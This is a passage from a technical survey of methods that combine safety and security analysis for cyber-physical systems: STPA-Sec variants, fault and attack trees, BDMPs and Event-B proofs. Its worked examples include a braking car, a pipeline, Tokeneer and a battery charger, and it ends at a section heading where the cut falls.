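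| Technique | Added threats | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between components | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases | 2 | Data flow and encryption |
| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| BPMN, a notation for business processes | 1 | An operator who installs a keylogger to learn the boat's manoeuvres and cargo |
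| STS-ml, a language for modelling social dependencies | 0 | – |

The data-flow diagram was also easy to produce, because the team could convert the control structure into it element by element. The team concluded that the data-flow diagram complements STPA-Sec best.

They then moved the security analysis earlier, to just after drawing the control structure. This time the data-flow diagram included links that do not directly control the boat, such as its 4G connection, which the study's presentation describes as easy to overlook when security comes late. The team identified four needs for encrypted communication, including between the remote controller and the boat's computer, and between the video cameras and the controllers. Tampering with any of these links could lead to an unsafe control action. The team concluded that analysing security first reveals more safety risks, and recommends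 doing a data-flow analysis both before and after STPA.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Torkildson and colleagues do not report how many unsafe control actions each order produced, so readers cannot tell how large the gain was. They were also analysing the same boat for a second time, and people tend to find more on a second look. Moreover, the 2018 analysis had used STPA-Sec without the data-flow diagram, and adding the diagram might by itself explain the improvement. To separate these effects, several teams would have to analyse the same system in different orders with the same techniques.

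The threat counts have similar limits. The difference between five threats and two is small and comes from a single boat, and counting treats missing encryption as equal to a hijacking. The finding about data flows is still the more convincing of the two, because there is a reason to expect it.

### The trouble with confidentiality

The table for "brake" shows that reason. None of its rows leads to H3, the hazard that an outsider can read the driver's journeys, because a thief can copy the record without affecting any command. Yu and colleagues trace the weakness to the control structure. STPA-Sec covers what a command does but not the channel that carries it, and the diagram omits data that plays no part in control. An analyst studying a software update would notice that the car might accept an illegal request, but might not notice that someone is listening in. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner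 had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, after applying STPA-Sec to a real automotive case.

In reply, Yu and colleagues developed STPA-DFSec, a variant that replaces the control structure with a data flow diagram. The diagram's elements are functions such as "encrypt", "transmit" and "check the signature". For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it does not run, runs in a harmful way, or takes too long. The causes may lie in the function itself, its inputs, how other functions call it, the computing resources it uses, or its links.

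Their test case was a digital key, which lets a driver lock and unlock a car from a smartphone. They listed four insecure behaviours for the function that encrypts data for the server. The phone may skip the encryption but report success, use a forged key, use an algorithm that an attacker has altered, or take so long that the exchange breaks off.

They also analysed the key with ordinary STPA-Sec and compared the results. The STPA-Sec scenario "someone has maliciously modified the phone's software" corresponded to three separate scenarios in STPA-DFSec. Conversely, one fault in a shared function, such as encryption, affected several commands. A designer can therefore use STPA-DFSec to find which data processing to repair and STPA-Sec to find which services would be affected.

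The comparison also weakens the original criticism a little. Using STPA-Sec, the team did find that an eavesdropper could steal the account name and password while the phone registers with the server. They had listed leaks of sensitive information at the start, which evidently prompted them to look. The *STPA Handbook* also allows for such losses. So STPA-Sec can uncover breaches of confidentiality, but its diagrams and prompts help little, and an analyst who thinks mainly about accidents may miss them.

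Yu and colleagues present STPA-DFSec as a complement to STPA-Sec. Their study left out random breakdowns and development errors, so it does not replace a safety analysis. They acknowledge that methods based on STPA do not rank the scenarios they produce, so a designer with a limited budget needs another way to set priorities. They analysed the digital key, a toy example, themselves and planned experiments with other groups of analysts.

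### Language models as analysts

All these methods take a lot of time. A system with ten controllers that each give five commands has 50 commands, so STPA requires the analyst to consider 200 combinations of command and category before looking for causes. Researchers have therefore started to give parts of the work to large language models.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, offer free software in which language models help fill in an STPA analysis and track how its entries connect. They tested it on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. However, comparison with these models can't reveal hazards that both the software and the people missed.

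On the security side, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe DefenseWeaver, a system in which several language models take different roles. It produces attack trees and risk ratings from a description of a car's components. In four industrial projects, it identified 11 critical attack paths. Penetration testers, who try out attacks with the owner's permission, confirmed them, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed them. The team also reports that it did better than human experts at building attack trees in six scenarios.

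The confirmed paths are stronger evidence than agreement with a human analysis, because somebody carried out the attacks. But they do not show how many paths the system missed, and a missed path is the more serious mistake in a critical system. Neither tool covers both hazards and attacks, since one completes hazard analyses and the other looks for attacks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a 2026 paper on hazard analysis by language models, proposes using STPA to check the model's work.

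## How can the combined risk of faults and attacks be calculated?

An analysis of hazards and attacks can leave a manufacturer with hundreds of unranked scenarios. To decide which ones are worth spending money on, engineers estimate how probable each cause is and work out how the causes combine. Most methods represent the causes as a tree.

### Fault trees and attack trees

In a *fault tree*, gates connect the unwanted event at the top to the failures that could cause it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if everything below it occurs, while the event above an OR gate occurs if anything below it does. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called leaves. *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* (Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues) traces fault trees to Bell Labs, where engineers introduced them in 1961 to study a ballistic missile.

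For the car with automated braking, the top event might be "the car does not brake for an obstacle". It occurs if the brake computer fails, or if the radar and the camera both fail. Suppose the probabilities of failure within a year are 0.0001 for the computer, 0.01 for the radar and 0.02 for the camera. The engineer multiplies the two sensor probabilities at the AND gate, which gives 0.0002 for the loss of both sensors. An OR gate with input probabilities *p* and *q* gives *p* + *q* − *pq*. The engineer subtracts *pq* because *p* + *q* double-counts the case in which both events occur. The probability of the top event is therefore just under 0.0003.

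A *minimal cut set* is a group of leaves that is just sufficient to cause the top event, so preventing any one of them prevents the accident by that route. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {computer} and {radar, camera}. Engineers can find them without knowing any probabilities. A cut set with a single member deserves early attention because one failure is enough to cause the accident.

An *attack tree* uses the same gates, but the top event is an attacker's goal and the leaves are steps in an attack. An intruder who wants to send the brake computer a forged reading could break in through the car's radio, or enter the car and plug a device into its diagnostic socket. Analysts often give the leaves a cost, a time or a required skill instead of a probability. Suppose the radio attack costs €50,000 to develop, while getting into the car costs €2,000 and the device €500. The engineer adds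 costs at the AND gate and takes the smaller total at the OR gate, so the cheapest attack costs €2,500.

### The mismatch at an OR gate

Fault trees and attack trees look alike, but an OR gate needs a different calculation when an attacker chooses among its leaves. Suppose the gate has two leaves with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. If they are independent faults, the gate's probability is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. If they are attacks and the attacker tries only the one more likely to succeed, it is 0.2. The gap widens with the number of leaves. With ten leaves at 0.1 each, the gate's probability is about 0.65 for faults and 0.1 for attacks.

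Stoelinga and colleagues point out the difference. They examined six methods that combine or extend the two kinds of tree, and found that none of the six accounts for it in its analysis. They conclude that a combined tree needs two kinds of OR gate.

An attacker who can try the second route after failing on the first succeeds with probability 0.28, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody has raised the alarm. If one leaf is a fault and the other an attack, 0.28 is also correct, because the fault can happen whatever the attacker decides. The gate that gives 0.2 is right only for an attacker with a single attempt.

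### Redundancy under attack

A larger error can arise when engineers rely on duplicate equipment, because one attack may disable both copies, as with the car's two radars. Suppose a refinery's shutdown system has two channels, either of which can stop the process, and each has a probability of 0.001 of failing when needed. If their faults are independent, both channels fail with probability 0.000001.

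Now suppose both channels run software with the same flaw, and the probability that an intruder has used the flaw to disable them is also 0.001. The probability of losing both channels is then about 0.001, because one attack disables both. An engineer who adds the attack below each channel and works up the tree as if the two copies were separate events gets about 0.002 for each channel and 0.000004 for both, which is about 1/250 of the correct value. The cut sets make the error visible because they now include {attack on the shared flaw}, which has only one member, as well as {fault in channel 1, fault in channel 2}.

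A *Bayesian network* can describe dependencies in which one event changes the probability of another without determining it. In this diagram, each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events it depends on. Kolb and colleagues note that fault trees and attack trees are special cases, in which the tables reproduce the AND and OR gates. If the two channels run slightly different versions of the software, the engineer might estimate that an attack on the shared flaw disables each one with probability 0.9. The probability that both channels fail is then about 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.00081.

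The engineer can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If both channels have failed, the possible causes are an attack, with a probability of 0.00081, and a coincidence of two faults, with a probability of 0.000001. The probability that an attack was the cause is therefore 99.9%, and it would still be 89% if attacks were a hundred times rarer. The staff at the refinery and the Polish heating plant might have found this calculation useful, though it leaves out accidental causes that affect both channels, such as botched maintenance.

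### Three ways to combine the trees

In 2009, Fovino and colleagues proposed attaching attack trees to the leaves of a fault tree. For example, the leaf "the radar sends no readings" can result from a corroded connector or from a successful attack in the tree below it. Given a probability for every leaf, the engineer can calculate the probability of the top event. Fovino and colleagues applied the method to a toxic spill at a chemical plant. It suits a safety team that already has a fault tree, but Kolb and colleagues point out that it models only the influence of attacks on faults. It cannot represent an intruder who waits for a breakdown, or one who causes a failure only as a first step towards stealing data.

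*Attack-fault trees*, which Kumar and Stoelinga presented in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017), can combine faults and attack steps anywhere in the tree. They also add a sequential AND gate, which requires the steps below it to happen one after another, and a functional dependency gate, which makes several components fail as soon as one event occurs. The functional dependency gate is needed to model the shared flaw.

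To calculate the result, software translates each leaf and gate into a small automaton with a clock and random delays. In *statistical model checking*, the software runs all the automata together many times and counts the runs in which the top event occurs. The same runs also give estimates of the cost and duration of an attack. However, the automata become unmanageably large for big trees. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) adds that the earlier work defines its measures only through the automata, so it is hard to judge whether a result corresponds to the system's actual weakness.

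Simulation is also inefficient for rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in a million per run, an engineer needs 100 million runs, on average, to see it a hundred times.

*Boolean logic driven Markov processes* (BDMPs) began as a safety method at the French electricity company EDF. A Markov process is a set of states with a rate for each move between them, where the next move depends only on the present state. A BDMP puts a Markov process at each leaf of a fault tree. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017), which models the emergency power supply of a nuclear plant, explains that a leaf typically has two modes, one for when a component is on standby and one for when it is in use. *Triggers* switch leaves between the modes. For instance, when the main supply fails, a trigger puts the standby generator into use, and the generator can then fail in new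 ways.

In the security version, an attack step is idle until a trigger activates it, and then takes a random time to succeed. The trigger matters because attackers usually have to complete steps in order. An attack with ten steps that average 15 days each takes 150 days on average if the steps run in sequence. If all ten start on the first day, as in an ordinary attack tree, the average is about 44 days.

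*Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (Bouissou, Khan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a BDMP diagram grows roughly in proportion to the system, but the number of combined states grows exponentially. Engineers can simulate the model or, for some kinds of BDMP, use faster methods based on minimal cut sets. They can also search only for the sequences of events that lead to the accident.

Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, applied that kind of search to Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Her inputs, taken from her own estimates and security consultants' writings, include an average of two days until somebody plugs in an infected USB stick and 15 days until the malware reaches a control computer. The model lists 24 successful sequences, and the probability of success levels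 off at 0.6 after about six months. Stuxnet had existed for at least a year before anyone discovered it. Kriaa attributes the gap partly to her rather high input values and partly to Stuxnet being discovered only after it had done damage.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. About 76% of the success probability comes from sequences in which the malware finds that the user already has administrator rights, which Kriaa assigned a probability of 0.7. Otherwise, the malware needs at least one of two Windows flaws to work, each with a probability of 0.5, so the probability of getting past this stage without existing rights is 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.225. The total probability of getting past it is therefore 0.925, and 0.7 divided by 0.925 is 76%. The model is useful for keeping track of a long attack, but this figure mainly reflects Kriaa's estimate of 0.7.

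### The pipeline

Several of these methods use the same test case, a hypothetical pipeline that carries a polluting liquid over hundreds of kilometres. In the design Kriaa describes, sensors measure pressure and flow, and a remote unit at each pump and valve compares its own pressure reading with its neighbour's. A large difference suggests that the pipe has broken. The unit then alerts the control centre, which orders every unit to stop the pumps and close the valves.

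In case the order does not arrive, each unit can also shut down its own pump or valve and tell its neighbours to do the same. This "reflex action", as Kriaa calls it, provides redundancy against breakdowns, but the sensors, units and control centre communicate over wireless links that an attacker may be able to reach. The top event, pollution, can result from faults alone, from an attack alone, or from a combination, such as a pipe bursting after an intruder has disabled the shutdown.

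*Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* modeled the pipeline with a BDMP, and Kumar and Stoelinga later converted the model into an attack-fault tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg simplified that tree to ask what an attacker can achieve in a given expected time. Each component has a probability of failing within one year, and each attack step has an expected time that the attacker will spend on it. If the defenders may detect a step, the attacker tries again 30 days later.

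The calculation considers the leaves one at a time, in an order that respects what the attacker knows at each point, and then works backwards. At a fault, it averages the probabilities of the two outcomes. At an attack step, it keeps both options, to spend or not to spend, and discards any option that costs at least as much as another without achieving more. Of 2³¹ possible strategies, about two billion, four remain:

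| Attacker's maximum outlay (attack time) | Probability of pollution within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.004 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The first row is the risk from faults alone. In the second, the attacker completes six steps and then depends on a component failing by itself, so spending a lot adds only 0.0019 to the probability. In the last row, spending another 5 raises the probability from about 5% to certainty. As Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg observes, an attacker who gets that far will usually take the last option.

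The certainty comes partly from the model's assumption that a step always succeeds once the attacker has spent the required time on it. That time is an average, so a real attacker might need much longer than 546. Still, a plant manager can learn from the table that protecting against the complete attack that takes the least time is worth more than protecting against the partial attacks listed above it.

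Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also uses a smaller example to show what information is worth to an attacker. A system has two components, and losing either one shuts it down. An attacker can disable a component only if it has a fault, which has a probability of 0.5, and must spend 10 to attack it. An attacker who cannot see the faults has to spend 20 attacking both components to succeed with probability 0.75. If the attacker can see the faults first, for example on a maintenance display that anyone on the network can read, they attack only a faulty component and achieve the same probability for at most 10.

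### Can anyone know the probability of an attack?

Fault rates usually come from records, but attack probabilities are usually guesses, and the combined risk can depend heavily on the guess. Suppose a controller has a dangerous fault rate of 0.000001 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability of a dangerous fault within a year is about 0.0087. If the probability of a successful attack in that year is 0.001, the combined probability is about 0.0097. If the attack probability is 0.1, the combined probability is about 0.108, and halving the fault rate, which could be expensive, would only reduce it to 0.104.

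Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, note that traditional risk assessment considers only physical failures, which in effect assumes that the probability of an attack is zero. Few engineers would defend that assumption for a networked plant, but they may not have a better estimate.

The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) quotes Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees to security in 2003, as writing that "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events". Stoelinga and colleagues say this is because attackers keep changing their targets and methods, so past data are of little value. An attacker may even choose a plant because its owner judged an attack improbable and spent nothing on defence, so a low estimate can make an attack more likely.

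One answer is to make the probability conditional on a particular attacker. In an attack-fault tree, an *attacker profile* states the attacker's resources and skills. The engineer can then estimate how likely a criminal group with a month and €100,000 is to succeed, without estimating whether such a group will try. The EVITA project on automotive security used a similar idea. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), it used attack trees to identify attack scenarios and estimate attack potentials. But someone still has to choose the profile, and a design that withstands the criminal group may not withstand an attack by a state.

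Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's cost bounds go further and drop the attack probability altogether. They give a list of attack costs, some of which penetration testers can check. However, these costs can fall sharply while the fault rates in the same tree stay the same. For example, an attack that took a specialist team a year becomes cheap once somebody publishes a program that carries it out.

Engineers can also rank attacks without predicting how often they will happen. Steiner and Liggesmeyer keep ordinary probabilities for faults but rate attacks as low, medium or high in the same tree, so a cut set that contains both has a probability and a rating. A cut set with a fault probability of 0.0001 and an attack rated high is worse than one with a fault probability of 0.000001 and an attack rated low. If the attack ratings were swapped, the method could not rank the two cut sets, and the engineer would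 have to use judgement. This seems more honest than multiplying the fault probability by an invented number, but engineers can't use it to show that a plant meets a numerical safety target.

Some analysts accept that the numbers are judgements. In one framework in Kolb and colleagues' survey, a probability measures the assessor's uncertainty, so analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Stoelinga and colleagues plan to combine recorded frequencies with such judgements. One of the tools they plan to use is Dempster-Shafer theory, in which an analyst doesn't have to assign all of their belief to particular outcomes. They also plan to model the attacker and defender as opponents in a game, so that the attacker's choices respond to the defence.

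An engineer who has to make a decision in the meantime can calculate how unlikely a successful attack must be for the system to meet its target. If the controller above must stay below 0.01 dangerous events a year and faults already account for 0.0087, the probability of a successful attack must be below about 0.0013. Nobody can measure that probability, but people can argue sensibly about whether fewer than one such controller in 770 will suffer a successful attack in a year, which would be a bold claim for equipment reachable from the internet.

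### How large are the models?

Many large case studies cover safety or security alone, but Kolb and colleagues found none that covers both together. The largest tree in their comparison has 24 gates, the largest BDMP has 19, and the chemical-plant example has eight. They describe the examples as small and illustrative, except for the pipeline, which they call medium-sized, and a study of an electrical grid.

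They also found that none of the methods introduced a new measure for the interaction between safety and security. Researchers calculated familiar quantities, such as the mean time to failure or the attacker's chance of success, and did not study the trade-off between the two. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's table of attack costs and probabilities, a newer measure, partly fills this gap. It shows what attackers gain by spending more, but not how much safety is lost when defenders add a lock.

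Later researchers have extended the trees in other ways. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds defences and applies the trees to spacecraft. *AFMT* adds maintenance, so that an operator can compare policies, but its example is again an oil pipeline. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* presents SAFT-GT, a set of software tools for the same kind of analysis.

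Kriaa's S-cube method avoids much of the slow work of drawing a large tree by hand. The user draws the plant's equipment, software and data flows, and the program combines the drawing with a library of typical components and the ways they can fail or be attacked. It then generates the accident sequences and estimates their probabilities. Kriaa applied the method to a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant. The survey left S-cube out because it is specific to industrial control systems.

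Drawing the tree automatically does not make the calculation easy. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. The pipeline needed a decision diagram of only 66 nodes, but a diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the leaves, and finding the best order is also NP-hard.

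## How can one model prove a design both safe and secure?

The calculations in the previous section depend on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. A proof doesn't need that number. The engineer decides which actions an attacker can take, adds them to a model of the system, and tries to prove that the system never reaches a forbidden state, whatever order the actions occur in. Several researchers use Event-B for this, partly because an engineer can start with a very simple model and add detail in steps.

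### A model in Event-B

An Event-B model consists of *variables*, whose values make up the system's current state, and *events*, which change those values. Each event has *guards*, the conditions under which it can happen, and *actions*, which set the variables' new values. The engineer tries to prove *invariants*, such as 2*bd* ≥ *v*² for the braking car. A separate part of the model, called the context, contains *axioms*, which are facts that never change, such as a fixed limit. If the guards of several events hold at once, any of those events may happen next, so a proof has to cover every order.

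A first example is Tokeneer, an access control system for a secure room called the enclave. It checks a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint before unlocking the door. Praxis, now part of Capgemini, specified it in an older formal notation, and other teams have since tried their methods on it. *Systematic hierarchical analysis of requirements for critical systems* (Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues, 2024) uses Tokeneer to demonstrate SHARCS, a method from the University of Southampton that combines Event-B with questions adapted from STPA.

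Their first model has two variables, both of them sets of people: *inEnclave*, the people in the room, and *authorisedUser*, the people who have permission to be there. The security requirement becomes an invariant:

*inEnclave* ⊆ *authorisedUser*

In words, everyone in the enclave is authorised. People can do two things, and a shorter paper by the same team, *Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B*, writes out both events:

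| Event | Guards | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | *user* ∉ *inEnclave* and *user* ∈ *authorisedUser* | *inEnclave* := *inEnclave* ∪ {*user*} |
| Leave | *user* ∈ *inEnclave* | *inEnclave* := *inEnclave* \ {*user*} |

The engineer now has to show that each event preserves the invariant. Let *v* stand for the variables and *t* for an event's parameters, such as *user*. Let *I* be the invariants, *G* the guards and *E* the new values. The *proof obligation*, which is the statement to prove for each event, is:

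*I*(*v*) ∧ *G*(*t*, *v*) ⇒ *I*(*E*(*t*, *v*))

The engineer proves that if the invariants hold and the guards allow an event, the invariants still hold afterwards. The engineer also proves that they hold at the start, for instance when the enclave is empty. The invariants therefore hold after the first event, after the second, and so on through every state the model can reach.

The invariant guarantees that everyone inside before "enter" is authorised, and the second guard guarantees that the person entering is too. "Leave" preserves the invariant because it only removes people. If the modeller forgets the second guard, the proof for "enter" fails. If Ann is authorised and already inside, for example, Bob can enter without being authorised, and the set {Ann, Bob} then breaks the invariant.

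The argument is the same length for any number of people, whereas each added person would triple the number of states a model checker has to visit.

The proof can also expose a vague requirement. The team's diagram for this level includes an authority that can grant and revoke permission. Suppose a modeller adds an event "revoke", whose only guard is that the person currently has permission. The proof obligation fails, because the person may be inside at the time. The authority could wait until the person leaves, or staff could escort them out first. The modeller could also decide that the invariant is too strict, because the written requirement only restricts who may *enter*. Someone has to choose between these options, because the proof doesn't show which is right.

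### Adding detail without losing the proof

The first model does not describe what keeps Bob out. To add that, the engineer writes a more detailed model and proves that it only does things that the abstract model allowed. This is *refinement*. If *w* stands for the detailed variables, *J* for the invariants that relate them to the abstract ones, and *H* for the guards of the detailed event, the central obligation is:

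*I*(*v*) ∧ *J*(*v*, *w*) ∧ *H*(*t*, *w*) ⇒ *G*(*t*, *v*)

The engineer proves that whenever the detailed event can happen, the abstract event could have happened too, so a refinement may make guards stricter but never looser. The engineer also proves that the detailed action has the same effect as the abstract one, and that any new event does not change the abstract variables. Every invariant of the abstract model then carries over to the detailed one.

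Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues first add a door. In the new model, a person at the door can walk in whenever the door is open, and nobody checks their permission at that moment. The obligation therefore becomes "if *user* is at the door and the door is open, then *user* is authorised". The first attempt at a proof fails, because nothing in the model rules out an unauthorised person at an open door. The missing statement is a new invariant:

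*door* = open ⇒ *atDoor* ⊆ *authorisedUser*

The refinement proof works with this invariant, but the events must now preserve it, which adds two requirements. The door may open only if everyone standing at it is authorised, and nobody may walk up to a door that is already open. Engineers can build equipment to meet the first requirement, but the second is an assumption about how people behave.

The team then stepped through scenarios with an animation tool and found two problems that the invariant proofs had not revealed. If someone walks off and leaves the door open, nobody else can ever approach it, and the model is stuck. The team fixed this by assuming that people close the door behind them. The second, worse problem is that an authorised person inside the enclave can't get out while an unauthorised person is standing at the door, because the door will not open. An unauthorised person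 could therefore trap staff inside just by standing there, which would be dangerous in a fire.

So the team replaced the invariant with a weaker one, which requires that whenever the door is open, either someone is in the enclave or at least one authorised person is at the door. An authorised person can now leave past a stranger, and people may approach an open door. To test the new design, the team added the event they wanted to prevent, in which an unauthorised person enters with no authorised person there to stop them. They proved that the event's guards contradict the invariant, so the event can never happen.

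This second model is closer to the original Tokeneer specification, which also relies on authorised users to prevent tailgating (following someone through the door). But it proves less than the first model. It shows only that an authorised person is present, and the modellers assume that this person will turn a stranger away. The invariant still holds if the only person inside is asleep or is the stranger's accomplice. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the more realistic model relies on stronger assumptions about people. The proof is useful mainly because it makes the engineer write those assumptions down.

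### One failure, followed down the levels

SHARCS repeats this procedure for each part of the design. The analyst negates the purpose of a part to obtain its possible failures, and asks how each action could cause them. Then the analyst proposes a component to prevent the failure and refines the model to include it. For the intruder, this produces a chain:

| Level | Failure | What the designers add |
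|---|---|---|
| Whole system | An unauthorised person enters the enclave | A secure door |
| Door | The door opens for an unauthorised person | A secure lock, and an alarm in case someone leaves the door open |
| Lock | The lock releases for an unauthorised person | A card that identifies who may enter |
| Card | An unauthorised person holds a card | A fingerprint check |

Read from the bottom up, the table describes an intrusion. Someone who should not have a card presents one, the lock releases, the door opens and the person walks in. The team points out that adding components sometimes moves a failure down to a level where an engineer can deal with it, rather than eliminating it.

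Sometimes that level is outside the model. The fingerprint reader checks that the person holding the card is the one who received it, so a thief can't use a stolen card. It doesn't help if the office issues a card to the wrong person, because that person's fingerprint will match. The proof therefore depends on the office issuing cards only to people who may enter.

New components also bring new failures. The reader may fail to recognise a genuine user, which has no counterpart at the card level, where there was no fingerprint to check. The lock might release before the reader has finished, so the engineer would have to return to the higher level and verify the lock again. The alarm works only if intruders stay out while it sounds, and people may start to ignore it if it often sounds for no reason.

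Working in levels makes each piece of the analysis smaller. The diagram of the finished design has three agents, seven components and 16 actions, while the first abstraction has two agents, two components and three actions. The analyst asks three of STPA's four questions about each action, leaving out the one about duration, so the full diagram gives 48 cases and the first abstraction gives nine. The total work may not shrink, since the analyst reaches the other actions later, but at each level the analyst considers only the actions that the new component introduces.

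### The same method for a level crossing

Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues also applied SHARCS to a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway. The safety requirement is that cars and trains are never on the crossing at the same time. In a minimal model, let *cars* and *trains* be the sets of cars and trains on the crossing, with the invariant that at least one set is empty. In the abstract model, a car may enter only if *trains* is empty.

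The next refinement adds a barrier, and a car enters whenever the barrier is up. The engineer has to prove that if the barrier is up, there is no train on the crossing. This proof fails for the same reason as the one about the door, and the engineer again has to add an invariant. To preserve it, a train may enter only when the barrier is down. The abstract model already requires the crossing to be clear of cars before a train enters. The mathematics is the same for the security of the door and the safety of the crossing.

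Logicians call any requirement of the form "this never happens" a safety property, even when it concerns intruders. This explains much of the claim that one method covers both safety and security. But Tokeneer was a security study and the level crossing a safety study, so neither tests whether one model can handle both kinds of requirement at once. The example of the person trapped in the enclave comes closest to such a test. The team notes that both systems are well known, so earlier knowledge of them may have influenced the results.

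A designer can put a guard only on events that the system controls. In *Formal analysis of safety and security requirements of critical systems*, Howard, Butler and colleagues illustrate an earlier combination of STPA and Event-B with a heated room for seedlings. They derive the requirement that nobody may switch the heater on when the temperature is in a critical range, and turn it into a guard on the event "switch on". They also suggest a stronger invariant, that the heater is never on in that range.

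Sunshine can also warm the room. If the heater is already on and the temperature is just below the critical range, this event breaks the invariant, although nobody has switched anything on. A guard on this event would not help, because nobody can stop the sun from shining. The system has to switch the heater off a little earlier, with enough margin for the fastest rise in temperature.

Attacks are also events the designer cannot forbid. Howard and colleagues ask how someone could modify, replay or jam the information in the system. A false temperature reading, for example, might lead the operator to switch on the heater in a room that is already too hot.

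### Attacks as events

*Co-engineering Safety and Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Vistbakka, Troubitsyna and colleagues, 2017) applies Event-B to the battery charging system of an electric car. It uses refinement to find the constraints that keep the system safe even during an attack, and to examine how security measures affect safety and vice versa. The toy charger below, which is not the paper's model, shows how such a proof can work.

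Let *charge* be the true charge of the battery, in whole per cent. Safety requires *charge* ≤ 100, because an overcharged battery can catch fire. The charger has no access to *charge*, only to *reported*, the last reading it received, and *fresh*, which is true if the charger has not yet acted on that reading.

| Event | Guards | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| A reading arrives | none | *reported* := *charge* and *fresh* := true |
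| Add charge | *fresh* = true and *reported* < 100 | *charge* := *charge* + 1 and *fresh* := false |

The proof fails at first, even without an attacker. The invariant *charge* ≤ 100 allows a state in which the true charge is 100 but a fresh reading is 50, and the charger would then raise the charge to 101. The model can never reach that state, because readings are correct on arrival and the charger discards each one after using it. The engineer has to rule it out with a second invariant: if *fresh* = true, then *reported* = *charge*. The proof then succeeds, because a fresh reading below 100 means that the true charge is at most 99, and adding one gives at most 100.

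ProB is a model checker that works with Rodin, the standard software for Event-B. It can help distinguish a missing invariant from a real flaw by searching for a sequence of events that ends in an overcharged battery.

An engineer can now add attacks as further events:

- Tampering: when the battery sends a reading, the attacker replaces it with any number.
- Spoofing: the attacker sends a reading in the battery's name, at any time.
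- Replay: the attacker records a genuine reading and sends it again later.
- Denial of service: the attacker blocks a reading, so *fresh* stays false.

Tampering and spoofing both break the second invariant. If the true charge is 100 and the false reading is 60, the charger adds one per cent, and it keeps charging while false readings arrive. The engineer can require an authentication code on each reading, which adds the guard "the attacker has the key" to both attack events in the model. With an axiom that the attacker does not have the key, neither event can happen, and the proof of safety succeeds. Safety now depends on that axiom, so it becomes a security requirement that someone has to meet, for example by storing the key in a protected chip.

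The code does not stop an attacker from recording a reading of 60 earlier in the evening and replaying it when the battery is full, because the recorded reading still carries a valid code. The proof fails again, and the engineer needs a second security requirement. Each reading could carry a number that increases each time, and the charger could reject any reading whose number is not higher than the last.

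Denial of service does not compromise safety in this design. The charger adds no charge without a fresh reading, so an attacker who blocks the readings only leaves the driver with a partly charged car. If the charger instead ran until the battery sent a "stop" message, an attacker could overcharge the battery by blocking that message. The safety proof would then have to assume that messages always arrive, which no authentication code can guarantee. The first design is better, but it is possible only because "off" is a safe state for a charger. A car's automatic brake has no equivalent safe state, since ignoring the radar could itself cause a collision.

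The designer could also fit a cut-off switch inside the battery that disconnects it at 100 per cent. The event "add charge" would then have the guard *charge* < 100, which refers to the true value. The first invariant would hold whatever messages an attacker sent, and the safety proof would assume that the switch works instead of that the key stays secret. Comparing these assumptions is a practical way to compare the designs. For example, a manufacturer may find it easier to test a switch than to keep a key secret for fifteen years.

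Troubitsyna and her colleagues have developed this approach over several papers. In early papers such as *Towards Security-Explicit Formal Modelling of Safety-Critical Systems* (Troubitsyna, Laibinis and colleagues, 2016), they look for mutual dependencies between safety and security mechanisms early in design. *Pattern-Based Formal Approach to Analyse Security and Safety of Control Systems* (Vistbakka and Troubitsyna, 2019) offers reusable patterns for modelling accidental faults and attacks together. In the charger, one event could represent both a broken sensor and a tampered reading, because either can put any number into *reported*. The remedies would differ, because a broken sensor inside the battery would produce a wrong reading with a valid authentication code.

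Troubitsyna (2024), in *Formal Analysis of Interactions Between Safety and Security Requirements*, extends the approach to networked control systems in general. An attack on such a system can cause a loss of control or keep operators from knowing what is happening. She uses refinement to derive the explicit security requirements that a system needs to be safe. In the charger, these would be the secrecy of the key and the rising message numbers. The engineer starts from safety and adds only the security requirements that the safety proof needs, so the result is not a complete list of what the system should protect.

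Writing such models takes time and expertise. Prokhorova, whose thesis is on Event-B for safety-critical systems, writes that formal modelling of complex systems can be labour-intensive and that engineers must first translate requirements from ordinary language. Poorhadi's doctoral thesis, *Formal Modelling of the Impact of Cyberattacks on Safety* (2025), automates part of the work. Engineers draw the system in SysML, a widely used diagram language, and software translates the drawing into Event-B.

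*Automated Integrated Analysis of Safety-Security Interactions for Railway Systems*, a 2023 seminar on the same approach, explains how to interpret failed proofs. Each safety requirement is an invariant, so a failed proof identifies a requirement that an attack would violate, unless the proof failed only because another invariant was missing. Once security engineers have ruled out those cases, they can use the remaining failures to decide which protections to build first.

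### Integrity and availability

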